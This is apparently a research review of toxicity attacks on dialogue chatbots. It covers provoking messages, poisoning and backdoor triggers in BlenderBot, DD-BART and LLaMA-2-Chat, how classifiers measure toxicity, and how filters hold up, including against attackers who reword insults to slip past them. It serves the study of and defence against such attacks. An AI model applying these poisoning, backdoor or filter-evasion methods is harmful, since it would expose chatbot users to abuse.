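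The attack's success is more consistent than the ranking of the three chatbots, which depends on how toxicity is measured. DialoGPT gave toxic replies to ToxicBuddy's original messages most often according to Perspective API, but the large BlenderBot did according to the dialogue safety classifier. DialoGPT also gave the fewest toxic replies to the bait, the toxic sentences and the polite conversation, so it seems to have been unusually vulnerable to messages like ToxicBuddy's rather than unusually toxic.

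That makes the explanation from Si and colleagues doubtful. They attribute DialoGPT's higher rate to its training on Reddit, and the medium BlenderBot's lower rate to safer fine-tuning data. But BlenderBot was also pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*). If its curated fine-tuning data had made BlenderBot safer in general, it should have handled bait and abuse better than DialoGPT, but the medium version handled both slightly worse.

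### Are larger chatbots more vulnerable?

ToxicBuddy's success rate was twice as high on the large BlenderBot as on the medium one, and Si and colleagues conclude from this that larger models tend to be more vulnerable. The large model's rate was also higher with the bait and the toxic sentences, so it does seem easier to provoke.

Size may not be the reason, because the medium model is also a distilled copy of the large one. Later in the same paper, Si and colleagues use the same two chatbots as evidence that distillation works as a defence. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. Training a second medium-sized BlenderBot directly on the original data, without a larger model to imitate, could separate them. Distillation would be the likely explanation if this new model were as toxic as the large one, and size would be if it were as safe as the distilled one.

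Other comparisons give the size claim little support. TwitterBot is about eight times as large as the small BlenderBot, but its non-toxic-to-toxic rate on 4chan posts was half the small BlenderBot's. On posts from all four Reddit forums, TwitterBot's rate was 1.5 to 2 times the small BlenderBot's. In Chen and colleagues' multi-turn tests, the small and large BlenderBots had almost the same rate of toxic replies to non-toxic messages, despite a thirtyfold difference in size. DialoGPT has an eighth of the large BlenderBot's parameters but had a higher rate on ToxicBuddy's original messages, according to Perspective API.

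### Optimised triggers travel less well

ToxicBuddy generates ordinary sentences. A trigger made by searching for the most effective tokens might depend more on the particular model, because the search can exploit quirks of that model's parameters. The trigger phrase that Wallace and colleagues found did carry over to a larger GPT-2, but both models belong to the same family.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested triggers on 13 open models and found that those optimised on one model did not consistently make others give unsafe answers, although researchers had come to believe they would. An attacker who finds a trigger that works on a downloaded model therefore can't assume it will work on a different one.

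Images designed to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests show a similar pattern. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* reports that these images transferred only partly, and in only two situations: when the models shared the same pretraining and starting parameters but had slightly different later training data, or when they were snapshots of one model at different points in training. Optimising an image against a larger group of models very similar to the target improved transfer considerably. The paper contrasts these results with earlier evidence that text attacks transfer well, so image attacks may transfer less easily than text attacks.

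An attack method may work better on some chatbots than on others, even when the attacker can repeat the search on each new victim. Si and colleagues adapted one of the trigger attacks that Mehrabi and colleagues had tested. Its non-toxic-to-toxic rate was 2.00% on DialoGPT and zero on the medium BlenderBot. ToxicBuddy did better on both, even though, unlike the trigger attack, it had no access to either chatbot's parameters. Natural messages may work on more chatbots because they exploit associations that many chatbots learn from similar conversations, though no one has tested this directly.

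### BlenderBot and DD-BART after poisoning

An injection attack carries over in a different sense. The attacker doesn't reuse a finished message, but repeats the whole procedure on a new victim. Weeks and colleagues did this with DD-BART and the medium BlenderBot, and concluded that BlenderBot was more resilient. These are the response toxicity rates at an injection rate of 30%:

| Attack | Test inputs | Source of insults | DD-BART | BlenderBot |
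|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Clean | Tweets | 1.52% | 0.56% |
| Indiscriminate | Clean | Trained toxic chatbot | 21.98% | 7.60% |
| Indiscriminate | Clean | Prompted GPT-J | 1.96% | 1.92% |
| Indiscriminate | Toxic | Tweets | 38.16% | 36.94% |
| Indiscriminate | Toxic | Trained toxic chatbot | 60.52% | 40.06% |
| Indiscriminate | Toxic | Prompted GPT-J | 31.34% | 43.22% |
| Backdoor | Trigger | Toxic chatbot, varied insults | 89.62% | 2.18% |
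| Backdoor | Trigger | Toxic chatbot, repetitive insults | 97.02% | 99.50% |

BlenderBot appears much more resistant to the attack than DD-BART when the trained toxic chatbot supplies the toxic text. On clean inputs, the gap between their toxicity rates is many times larger than the variation between trials, and it widens at an injection rate of 40%, where the rates are 35.40% for DD-BART and 8.70% for BlenderBot. When prompted GPT-J supplies the text instead, the gap disappears on clean inputs and reverses on toxic inputs, where BlenderBot is more toxic than DD-BART at every injection rate from 5% upwards.

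One reason may be that DD-BART and the trained toxic chatbot both derive from BART. BlenderBot's rates on toxic inputs stay between 37% and 43% whatever the source of the insults, while DD-BART's range from 31% to 61%. BlenderBot may therefore seem resilient partly because DD-BART is especially vulnerable to text from a related model. This can't be the full explanation, because BlenderBot also did better on clean inputs when the insults came from tweets.

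At very low injection rates, BlenderBot has a clearer advantage with rude users. When the attacker poisoned 1% of conversations, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 4.7% of toxic inputs with all three sources, compared with 9.6% to 13.8% for DD-BART. After retraining without an attacker, the two chatbots had almost the same rate, 0.58% and 0.64%, so a lower starting rate does not explain BlenderBot's advantage.

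The backdoor results depend even more on the insults. These are BlenderBot's response toxicity rates on inputs that contain the trigger:

| Injection rate | Varied insults | Repetitive insults |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34% | 7.44% |
| 5% | 8.06% | 28.40% |
| 10% | 6.48% | 70.58% |
| 20% | 2.50% | 97.20% |
| 30% | 2.18% | 99.50% |
| 40% | 2.36% | 99.88% |

BlenderBot can evidently learn to link a rare word with abuse. When the insults are repetitive, the backdoor works almost every time at injection rates of 20% and above, and clean inputs draw toxic replies less than 0.6% of the time. With varied insults, the backdoor peaks at 8% and then weakens as the attacker adds more poison.

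BlenderBot may also have learned to link the trigger with the varied insults without showing it, if no single insult became more probable than a polite reply. Measuring the total probability that BlenderBot gives to insults after the trigger would test this. If that probability is high, the resistance comes from how the chatbot chooses its replies, and a developer who changed that method could expose the backdoor by accident.

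### Does curated training data explain the difference?

Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted because its fine-tuning data emphasised traits such as empathy. Cheruvu and colleagues later claimed more strongly that this emphasis "causes" BlenderBot to be less toxic, citing the 2023 study among others.

Roller and colleagues say that this fine-tuning can reduce toxicity learned from large datasets. Their claim is about what a chatbot says after its developers have trained it, so it doesn't show that the chatbot will resist later training on insults. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) give a reason to doubt that it will. Working with a BlenderBot model, they warn that if developers clean only the fine-tuning data, the model can still remember and use offensive language it saw in pretraining. They also warn that a model never exposed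 to offensive language may handle it badly, because chatbots often copy what the user has just written.

BlenderBot and DD-BART differed in much more than their conversation training:

| | DD-BART | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 140 million parameters | 400 million, distilled from a larger model |
| Pretraining | General text, mostly clean | Reddit discussions |
| Conversation training | DailyDialog | Four curated datasets |
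| Batch size in retraining | 8 pairs | 128 pairs |
| Learning rate in retraining | 0.000001 | 0.000007 |
| Simulated benign users | A larger BlenderBot | A copy of the victim |
| Related to the trained toxic chatbot? | Yes, through BART | No |

The training settings could matter a good deal. Both chatbots went through 60,000 pairs six times, but DD-BART used smaller batches, so its parameters were updated 45,000 times and BlenderBot's only about 2,800 times. BlenderBot's learning rate was seven times as high, which only partly makes up for this. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives a rough idea of how far training could move each parameter, and by that measure DD-BART's parameters could move 2.3 times as far. A chatbot whose parameters have moved less will generally keep more of its old, polite behaviour.

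The simulated users may also have helped BlenderBot stay polite. Its benign training responses came from a copy of itself, so they resembled what it already said. DD-BART had to learn another model's style of polite conversation while the attacker was teaching it insults. After retraining without an attacker, BlenderBot had a perplexity of 1.79 on this kind of conversation, and DD-BART had 2.71. For a ten-token reply, this means BlenderBot gave the expected polite reply about 60 times the probability that DD-BART did. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently, but an insult would have needed a higher probability to displace the polite reply in BlenderBot.

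BlenderBot's training data also overlaps with the test data. One of its four curated datasets, ConvAI2, is a version of PersonaChat, from which Weeks and colleagues took their clean test inputs. BlenderBot had therefore been trained on polite replies to very similar messages, while DD-BART had not. This would help on clean and trigger inputs but not on toxic inputs, which came from Reddit. That fits the results fairly well, since BlenderBot's largest advantages were on clean and trigger inputs. If this overlap explains the advantages, the curated data helped because it resembled the test inputs rather than because it taught empathy, and users who talk about other things might get less protection.

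The backdoor results are the hardest to reconcile with the empathy explanation. A chatbot generally disinclined to insult people should resist repetitive insults as well as varied ones, but BlenderBot resisted only the varied ones. Its resistance seems more likely to come from difficulty learning or producing many different insults than from a learned habit of kindness.

### Three victims and two kinds of toxicity

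Cheruvu and colleagues poisoned BlenderBot, BART and LLaMA-2-Chat with ready-made toxic examples. This removes two problems with the earlier comparison, because the insults did not come from a chatbot related to one of the victims, and no chatbot learned from simulated conversations with itself. They tested openly offensive language separately from their subtler category, which includes agreement with toxic remarks. These are the response toxicity rates in toxic contexts, averaged over three trials:

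| Training data | BlenderBot | BART | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (offensive test) | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| 30% offensive | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% |
| Clean (subtler test) | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| 10% subtler toxicity | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |

The attack raised the toxicity rate of every victim, including LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. LLaMA-2-Chat was the most toxic of the three after training on offensive language but the least toxic after training on subtler toxicity. Which chatbot appears most at risk therefore depends on the type of toxicity tested.

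The figures are best compared within a row. The two categories had different injection rates, test contexts and classifiers, so the higher numbers for subtler toxicity don't show that it is easier to teach.

BlenderBot was less toxic than BART in both categories, which gives some support to Weeks and colleagues' ranking. However, the test favoured BlenderBot in some ways. The clean training data came from PersonaChat, and BlenderBot had already been trained on a version of it. Cheruvu and colleagues also chose each model's training settings based on how well it learned clean conversation, as a developer might. As a result, BART had more exposure to the toxic examples, with ten passes through the offensive data and eight through the subtler data, compared with BlenderBot's four through each.

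LLaMA-2-Chat went through the data only three times, so repetition can't explain why it learned so much offensive language. It may have been the best of the three models at imitating conversation, whether polite or abusive. After training on clean data, its replies were much closer to the human replies in PersonaChat, with a measured distance of 0.10, compared with 0.67 for BART and 0.94 for BlenderBot.

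In the experiments on subtler toxicity, LLaMA-2-Chat was also the best imitator, but it was the least toxic victim. Its safety training might have helped more there, or the smaller models might have found this category unusually easy to learn. The largest part of the category was agreement with toxic remarks, which takes only a short, generic reply, whereas offensive replies have to be more varied. The second explanation would fit BlenderBot's backdoor results, where it readily learned repetitive insults but hardly learned varied ones. Cheruvu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

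These results provide little evidence about the effect of architecture. LLaMA-2-Chat was the only decoder-only victim, and its size, safety training or fine-tuning method could equally have raised or lowered its rates. The results also cannot show whether the designs differ in how they treat polite users, because all three victims gave almost no toxic replies to non-toxic contexts.

### An experiment that would isolate architecture

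No existing chatbot family offers a clean comparison of encoder-decoder and decoder-only designs. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) comes closest, because it describes models of both designs pretrained on similar data. But the encoder-decoder version has 3 billion parameters and the decoder-only versions have 30 billion and 175 billion, so size changes along with architecture. Models labeled "encoder-decoder" can also differ widely. Roller and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot only two encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, which makes it closer to a decoder-only model than the name suggests.

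A fair test would need pairs of models that differ only in design. Researchers would train an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model on the same text, with the same tokens, and then fine-tune both on the same conversations. They could match the models' sizes by number of parameters or by computation per token. With equal parameters, an encoder-decoder does less computation per token, because each token passes through only one of its two networks. Testing one pair matched each way would show whether the choice matters. Google DeepMind's 2025 comparison of the two designs suggests that a large laboratory could do this.

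Each design would need two versions, one fine-tuned on conversations chosen for empathy and similar traits and the other on ordinary polite conversations. If architecture matters, the two designs should differ after both kinds of fine-tuning, and if curated data matters, the two versions of each design should differ. Comparing all four versions would also show whether curated data protects only one design, which comparing two finished chatbots could not.

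The attack would also have to be the same for every model:

- **Training conversations:** a fixed set of dialogues, with the benign turns written by people or by a model unrelated to any victim.
- **Insults:** both varied and repetitive ones, from a source unrelated to the victims, at several injection rates.
- **Retraining:** the same number of passes and updates, with a second run in which each model gets the settings that suit it best.
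- **Test inputs:** clean, toxic and trigger inputs from datasets that none of the models has seen.
- **Measurement:** the same method of choosing replies, more than one toxicity classifier, and the probability that each model gives to insults it does not produce.

In dialogue-based learning, the victim model's own replies become part of the context, which fixed dialogues would not capture. Researchers could add live conversations after seeing how the models behave on identical data.

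Testing the curated-data explanation alone would take much less computing power. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of BART on BlenderBot's curated datasets, leaving out ConvAI2, and another on an equal amount of DailyDialog and similar polite conversation. They could then repeat Weeks and colleagues' attack on both with identical settings. The two copies would have the same pretraining, size and architecture, so a lower rate of toxic responses in the first would be good evidence that the curated conversations protect a chatbot. Each retraining run would need about as much computing power as one of the original DD-BART runs.

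## How is toxicity measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

The attacks on chatbots produced far more replies than people could read, so researchers used software to classify which ones were toxic. That software makes enough mistakes to change some of the published rates by almost half. The rates also depend on which messages the researchers sent and on whether the software was given the conversation or only the reply.

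### The classifiers and their errors

The 0.5 threshold that Si and colleagues and Chen and colleagues apply to Perspective API's scores is a convention. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a score doesn't correspond to how severe a text is, how common such texts are or how many readers would object to it.

Si and colleagues also used a dialogue safety classifier and a public list of offensive words. The list was nearly useless because at most 0.2% of the replies to ToxicBuddy's messages contained a listed word or phrase, even when Perspective API flagged about 10%.

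Weeks and colleagues built their own classifier by fine-tuning BERT, a language model often used for classification, on 128,000 Wikipedia comments, about a tenth of them toxic. They set it to avoid false alarms, which meant it missed more toxic replies. Cheruvu and colleagues trained one BERT classifier for offensive language and another for subtler toxicity, using the same collections they took the poisoning data from for their attacks.

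In the table, precision is the share of flagged texts that were really toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flagged.

| Study | Classifier | Text it sees | Precision | Recall | Source of the test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | Reply | 53% | 64% | Queries and replies labelled by three of the authors |
| Si and colleagues | Dialogue safety classifier | Reply | 78% | 27% | As above |
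| Weeks and colleagues | BERT | Reply | 95.8% | 65.9% | Wikipedia comments |
| Cheruvu and colleagues | BERT, offensive language | Context and reply | 91.3% | 59.9% | The collections used in the attack |
| Cheruvu and colleagues | BERT, subtler toxicity | Context and reply | 86.1% | 59.7% | As above |

Elsewhere, the same papers report 21% for the safety classifier's recall and 80.06% for the precision on subtler toxicity. The different values in the table fit the papers' other results better.

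Si and colleagues consider Perspective API accurate enough for their purposes, but they judged nearly half of the sentences it flagged to be harmless, including a reply saying that something "just makes you look silly". The API also missed a reply claiming not to know a single successful Black person. The check was small, with the three authors labelling 950 sentences. Their agreement figures imply that only about 100 were toxic, so the 64% recall has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

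### Correcting a rate

If the precision and recall are known, a measured rate can be corrected:

$$\text{true rate} \approx \text{measured rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

At an injection rate of 30%, the classifier flagged the retrained DD-BART's replies to 21.98% of clean inputs as toxic, or about 220 in every 1,000. The classifier's precision was 95.8%, so about 211 of those replies were toxic. Its recall was 65.9%, so those 211 were only about two-thirds of all the toxic replies. The total was therefore about 320, which gives a corrected rate of 32%. For ToxicBuddy's best result on the large BlenderBot, the correction instead lowers the rate, from 10.57% to about 8.8%.

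The formula assumes that the classifier makes errors on the chatbot's replies as often as it did on its test texts. Several results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. In the backdoor attack on DD-BART with varied insults, the classifier flagged 89.62% of replies to trigger inputs, which the formula converts to an impossible 130%. For BART trained on subtler toxicity, the formula converts 79.8% to 115%.

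The classifiers must have recognised these replies more easily than their test texts. For DD-BART, this is probably because the same classifier had helped to choose the insults. Its recall was 96.67% when Weeks and colleagues used it to screen the injected data, and correcting for that recall would hardly change the 21.98%. The true rate for this attack could therefore be anywhere from about 22% to 32%, and is probably nearer 22%.

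The classifier's false-alarm rate also differs between Wikipedia comments and chatbot replies. Its results on Wikipedia comments imply that it flags about 0.33% of harmless texts, or about 16 in 5,000, but it flagged none of the 5,000 replies that DD-BART gave to clean inputs after retraining without an attacker. Polite small talk is evidently easier to classify than arguments between Wikipedia editors.

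Si and colleagues measured the same attack with two classifiers, which allows another check. For ToxicBuddy's best result on the large BlenderBot, the safety classifier flagged 9.43% of replies, close to Perspective API's 10.57%. After correction, the figures are 27% and 8.8%. The safety classifier's figure includes replies to a few toxic messages, but this can't explain a threefold gap. At least one classifier's error rates on these replies must have differed from those used in the correction.

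Precision is especially unreliable because it falls when toxic texts are rarer or harmless texts are harder to classify. At the same threshold, Perspective API had a precision of 53% in Si and colleagues' sample but 99% in a test by Cheruvu and colleagues. Half the examples in that test were toxic, and the harmless ones came from PersonaChat's friendly conversations.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that avoids precision:

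$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here *p̂* is the measured rate, *q*₁ is the recall, and *q*₀ is the share of harmless texts that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. With the Wikipedia error rates, the formula gives 33% for DD-BART's measured 21.98%. This corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from a human-labelled sample and include the sample's uncertainty in the result. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled texts are enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. Weeks and colleagues could have labelled 200 of DD-BART's replies with little effort.

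Comparing two chatbots requires a labelled sample from each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one model's error rates to correct another's results can reverse which model appears better. The simple correction, multiplying all of Weeks and colleagues' rates by 1.45, leaves DD-BART and BlenderBot in the same order, which could be wrong if the classifier detects one chatbot's insults more easily than the other's.

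### The choice of test inputs

The same poisoned DD-BART gave toxic replies to toxic inputs nearly three times as often as to clean ones. Weeks and colleagues took the toxic inputs from Reddit threads in which a toxic comment had received a toxic reply, to make a toxic reply from the chatbot as likely as possible. Even the higher rate therefore doesn't measure how often a typical rude user would get one.

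The non-toxic-to-toxic rate excludes toxic messages, so it is bound to be low for openly offensive inputs. Si and colleagues compared ToxicBuddy with offensive messages written by crowdworkers. On the large BlenderBot, the rate was 6.67% for ToxicBuddy and 1.00% for the crowdworkers, which Si and colleagues take as evidence of ToxicBuddy's effectiveness. The average Perspective score of the replies was almost identical, at 0.180 for ToxicBuddy and 0.182 for the crowdworkers. ToxicBuddy may still have been more effective, because the safety classifier flagged 5.80% of the replies to its messages and only 1.00% of the replies to the crowdworkers.

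Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because the victims, classifiers, denominators and inputs all differ. The inputs differ most, since ToxicBuddy sent messages designed to provoke the chatbot, while the indiscriminate attack was tested with friendly small talk. ToxicBuddy's best rate on the large BlenderBot was 10.57%, while the indiscriminate attack at a 30% injection rate made the medium BlenderBot respond toxically to 7.60% of clean inputs. The simple correction changes these rates to 8.8% and 11.0%, which reverses their order, but neither order is much evidence of whether well-chosen messages or poisoning is more effective.

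### Judging a reply with or without its context

Si and colleagues and Weeks and colleagues judged replies without their context, so their rates largely leave out harmful agreement.

Cheruvu and colleagues' classifiers read the context as well as the reply. If toxic replies usually follow toxic contexts in the training data, such a classifier can learn to flag the context and ignore the reply. Cheruvu and colleagues reduced this risk by including harmless replies from the same collections as the toxic ones. They found almost no toxic replies to polite contexts, but they don't give separate error rates for those contexts, so it is unclear how well their classifiers would detect an unprovoked insult.

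Giving context to a classifier designed for single comments doesn't solve the problem. In Cheruvu and colleagues' tests of existing tools, Perspective API flagged 84% of the examples in which someone agreed with a toxic remark, but possibly only because of the remark itself. It flagged only about 20% of the examples in which a reply overlooked signs of distress. Such examples often contain no hostile words.

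### Dialect and mentions of minorities

Perspective API's errors affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues review evidence that the API disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, and misses much of the hatred directed at marginalised groups. In an early test by its developers, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

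Many of ToxicBuddy's messages concern Jewish people, race or immigration. A chatbot that answers such a message will often name the group, and the name alone may raise the toxicity score. The measured rate could therefore be too high for questions about ethnicity compared with questions about films. Veiled prejudice without slurs would bias the rate downward.

Using another classifier doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Weeks and colleagues' Wikipedia comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. Si and colleagues found that Perspective API agreed 96% of the time with ToxicBert, another classifier built on Jigsaw's data. This agreement is weak evidence that either classifier is right, since both may have learned the same mistakes.

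### Perspective API is closing

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February. It offers no help with migration and names no successor, mentioning only that Perspective inspired other tools. Researchers were still using Perspective this year, for instance in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026).

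Repeating the older measurements was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to select an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Two studies that both used "Perspective API at 0.5" may therefore have used quite different classifiers.

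Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts. These will help researchers calibrate new tools against Perspective, but researchers can't use them to score a new chatbot's replies. Hartmann and colleagues find no ready replacement that has both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can be downloaded, but they apply whatever definition of harm the user writes in the prompt.

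### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general language model whether a text is toxic. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) did this for posts on X because Perspective scores estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. It used a small Gemma model to save money, although GPT-4.1-nano had performed better in its tests.

Language models can detect much more toxicity than the older tools. Cheruvu and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat whether it was safe to continue a conversation, and treated "no" as a toxic label. The 13-billion-parameter version flagged 86% of their offensive examples, compared with 52% for Perspective API, and 98% of what it flagged was toxic. But the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 70-billion-parameter version flagged 73% on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten wordings.

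In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), small classifiers fine-tuned to recognise toxicity did slightly better than the language models, and Perspective API did no better than chance.

Language-model judges are more dependable on yes-or-no questions than on finer scales. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a language model's agreement with native Hindi speakers was 0.84 on whether a response was safe, but 0.70 on a five-point scale of harm. Judges also do best where people agree with each other, as *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found for ratings of conversational replies in general. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for other undesirable behaviour, usefully reports both its judge's agreement with people (0.71) and people's agreement with each other (0.76), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second figure shows how much agreement readers could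 reasonably expect from the judge.

### Does the chatbot still converse well?

An attacker wants the chatbot to seem normal, so researchers also measure conversation quality. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a reference reply *r* to a context *c*:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the correct tokens a probability of 25% on average (a geometric mean). A model scores better on this measure when it predicts one particular reply, although many others might be just as good.

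The other measures examine the replies that the chatbot actually writes. GRADE scores how well a reply fits its context, from 0 to 1, using a language model and a network of associated words. GRUEN scores grammar, repetition and focus, and ignores the context. Fréchet BERT distance compares a whole set of generated replies with a set of human ones. A language model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance is

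$$\lVert \mu_g-\mu_h\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_h-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_h)^{1/2}\right)$$

where *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of those numbers for the generated (*g*) and human (*h*) replies. A smaller distance means that the two sets are more alike.

None of these measures is designed to detect toxicity. A toxic reply such as "Your umbrella is as ugly as you are" is grammatical and fits a conversation about umbrellas. When Cheruvu and colleagues poisoned LLaMA-2-Chat with offensive language, it became almost six times as toxic in toxic contexts. Its GRADE score stayed at 0.606, its Fréchet distance improved slightly from 0.102 to 0.098, and its perplexity rose only from 4.27 to 5.31. They calculated these scores on harmless contexts, where the chatbot remained polite, so the scores were not wrong, but a developer who monitored only conversation quality would have missed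 the attack.

Averages can also hide occasional toxic replies. In the backdoor attack on DD-BART with varied insults, the average GRADE score on clean inputs rose from 0.825 without an attack to 0.867 at a 30% injection rate, even though about 3% of clean inputs now got a toxic reply.

### Chatbots in place of users

Weeks and colleagues used chatbots to simulate benign users, and say they don't know how this affected the attacks. The effect can't be determined from the quality scores, which measure whether the victim still converses well, not whether the simulated users behave like people.

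The simulated conversations were probably much more predictable than real ones. BlenderBot's perplexity was 38.65 on human conversations before retraining and 1.79 on simulated ones afterwards, equivalent to average token probabilities of about 3% and 56%. Retraining caused some of this drop, but the uniformity of the simulated text probably contributed too.

This could bias the results in either direction. Uniform politeness makes the attack harder because the attacker has to overcome a consistent habit in the model. But real users are sometimes rude without any attacker, and others answer rudeness calmly, so insults would follow toxic contexts less consistently than in the simulated data. Researchers could test this without exposing anyone to new abuse by adding insults to recorded conversations between people and chatbots. The recorded chatbot would not react to the insults, but the benign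 turns would be real.

### What a comparable evaluation should report

- the classifier's exact version, threshold and any prompt, and whether it saw the context
- its recall and false-alarm rate on a human-labelled sample of each victim's replies, with the level of agreement between the human labellers
- separate toxicity rates for clean, toxic and trigger inputs, with and without the attack
- where the test inputs came from and how the researchers selected them
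- how the chatbot chose its replies, how many trials the researchers ran and how much the results varied
- who or what played the benign users
- the replies themselves, shared under controlled access if necessary, so that others can score them again when the classifier is no longer available

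## Do toxicity filters stop these attacks?

Toxicity filters block most of the abuse when the attacker doesn't try to evade them. They block much less from an adaptive attacker, who knows about the filter and words the abuse to get past it. Even when nobody is trying to evade the filter, the chatbot can still end up quite toxic, because a few hundred missed examples may be enough to teach it to give toxic responses.

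### Where a filter can act

A filter consists of a toxicity classifier and a rule for handling the text it flags. A training filter deletes flagged context-response pairs before the chatbot learns from them, so it mainly defends against injection. A reply filter checks each reply before the chatbot sends it, which can help against both injection and query-time attacks.

Weeks and colleagues tested a filter on the training data, both alone and with a second stage that checks replies. In the second stage, the chatbot writes 20 candidate replies to each message and discards those the classifier flags. If the classifier flags all 20, the chatbot sends the one with the lowest toxicity score.

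They also tested control tokens, which leave the toxic pairs in the training data. The developer uses the classifier to sort the pairs, then puts one marker before the context if the response is toxic and another if it is clean. The model learns to write differently after each marker, and once it is in use, the system puts the clean marker before every context. The classifier is again the weak point, because if it misses an insult, the model trains on that insult under the clean marker and learns it as an acceptable reply.

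### Defences against query-time attacks

Si and colleagues tried three defences against ToxicBuddy, their generator of harmless-looking messages:

- **A safety filter on replies.** Its developers had trained the classifier to withstand messages that people wrote to fool it. The system replaces a flagged reply with a marker, and the developer decides what the user gets instead.
- **Distillation.** A smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token, instead of learning only which token was correct. The test compared the large BlenderBot with the medium one, its distilled copy.
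- **Recovery training.** The large BlenderBot received further training on SaFeRDialogues, a set of 10,000 conversations in which crowdworkers give feedback on an offensive remark and steer the conversation back to something pleasant.

The table gives the non-toxic-to-toxic rates for the three versions of ToxicBuddy:

| Victim model | Defence | ToxicBuddy | Trained on the 25 best clusters | With common openings |
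|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (large) | None | 6.67% | 10.57% | 9.90% |
| | Safety filter | 0.80% | 1.07% | 1.23% |
| | Recovery training | 2.77% | 3.97% | 5.73% |
| BlenderBot (medium) | Distillation | 3.27% | 4.03% | 3.97% |
| | Distillation and safety filter | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| DialoGPT (medium) | None | 8.27% | 10.43% | 10.70% |
| | Safety filter | 2.93% | 2.90% | 3.83% |

The safety filter removed about nine-tenths of the toxic replies from both BlenderBot models and about two-thirds from DialoGPT. Perspective API, which classified the replies, may have wrongly flagged some of the remaining ones as toxic.

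Si and colleagues say the filter causes a significant loss of usefulness, because people who send inoffensive messages don't get a proper answer, but they don't measure this loss. Their other results suggest that it is small in polite conversation, where a different safety classifier flagged at most 0.31% of the three chatbots' replies. The loss could be greater for people who want to discuss politics or religion, if the filter also blocks reasonable replies about them.

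Distillation did not seem to reduce fluency. On polite conversation, the medium BlenderBot's replies had a perplexity of 27.3 under GPT-2, compared with 28.0 for the large model's. Perplexity doesn't show whether the replies made sense in context. The medium model's smaller size could also explain its lower toxicity.

Chen and colleagues found further reason to doubt that distillation makes a chatbot safer. Their chatbot ToxicChat, which escalates over several turns, drew at least one toxic reply in 33% of conversations with the large BlenderBot and 5% with the medium one, but 60% with the small one, which they also describe as distilled. They suggest that the small model is unusually sensitive to its input.

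Recovery training cut ToxicBuddy's success by 42% to 62%. The effect was probably limited because the training conversations show how to respond after someone has objected to a remark. ToxicBuddy sends a single message in a new conversation, where no one has objected yet.

The safety filter also worked fairly well in longer conversations. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the share of conversations with a toxic reply from 60% to 10% on the small BlenderBot, from 33% to 2% on the large one, and from 41% to 9% on the large DialoGPT. They seem to have applied the filter to finished conversations. In real use, a blocked reply would not become part of the context, so later replies might be less toxic than these figures suggest.

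Their averages over several versions of the attack are less reliable. The introduction gives 5.1%, 2.3% and 2.5% as non-toxic-to-toxic rates, but the results section gives the same numbers as the share of conversations with any toxic reply. The DialoGPT average of 2.5% is also too low to be the mean of four versions if two of them scored 9% and 2%, as reported.

The attacker didn't adapt to the filter in either study. An attacker could retrain ToxicBuddy on only those messages whose toxic replies passed the filter, but the results above don't show how well that would work.

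### Filters against injected insults

Weeks and colleagues tested their defences at an injection rate of 30%, with insults from their trained toxic chatbot. They ran the training filter with two different classifiers: their own BERT model, and Perspective API with a threshold of 0.5. The two-stage filter and the control tokens used the BERT model. The table gives DD-BART's response toxicity rates, first for the original insults and then for insults that an adaptive attacker had reworded:

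| Defence | Clean inputs, original insults | Clean inputs, reworded insults | Toxic inputs, original insults | Toxic inputs, reworded insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.98% | 18.74% | 60.52% | 56.80% |
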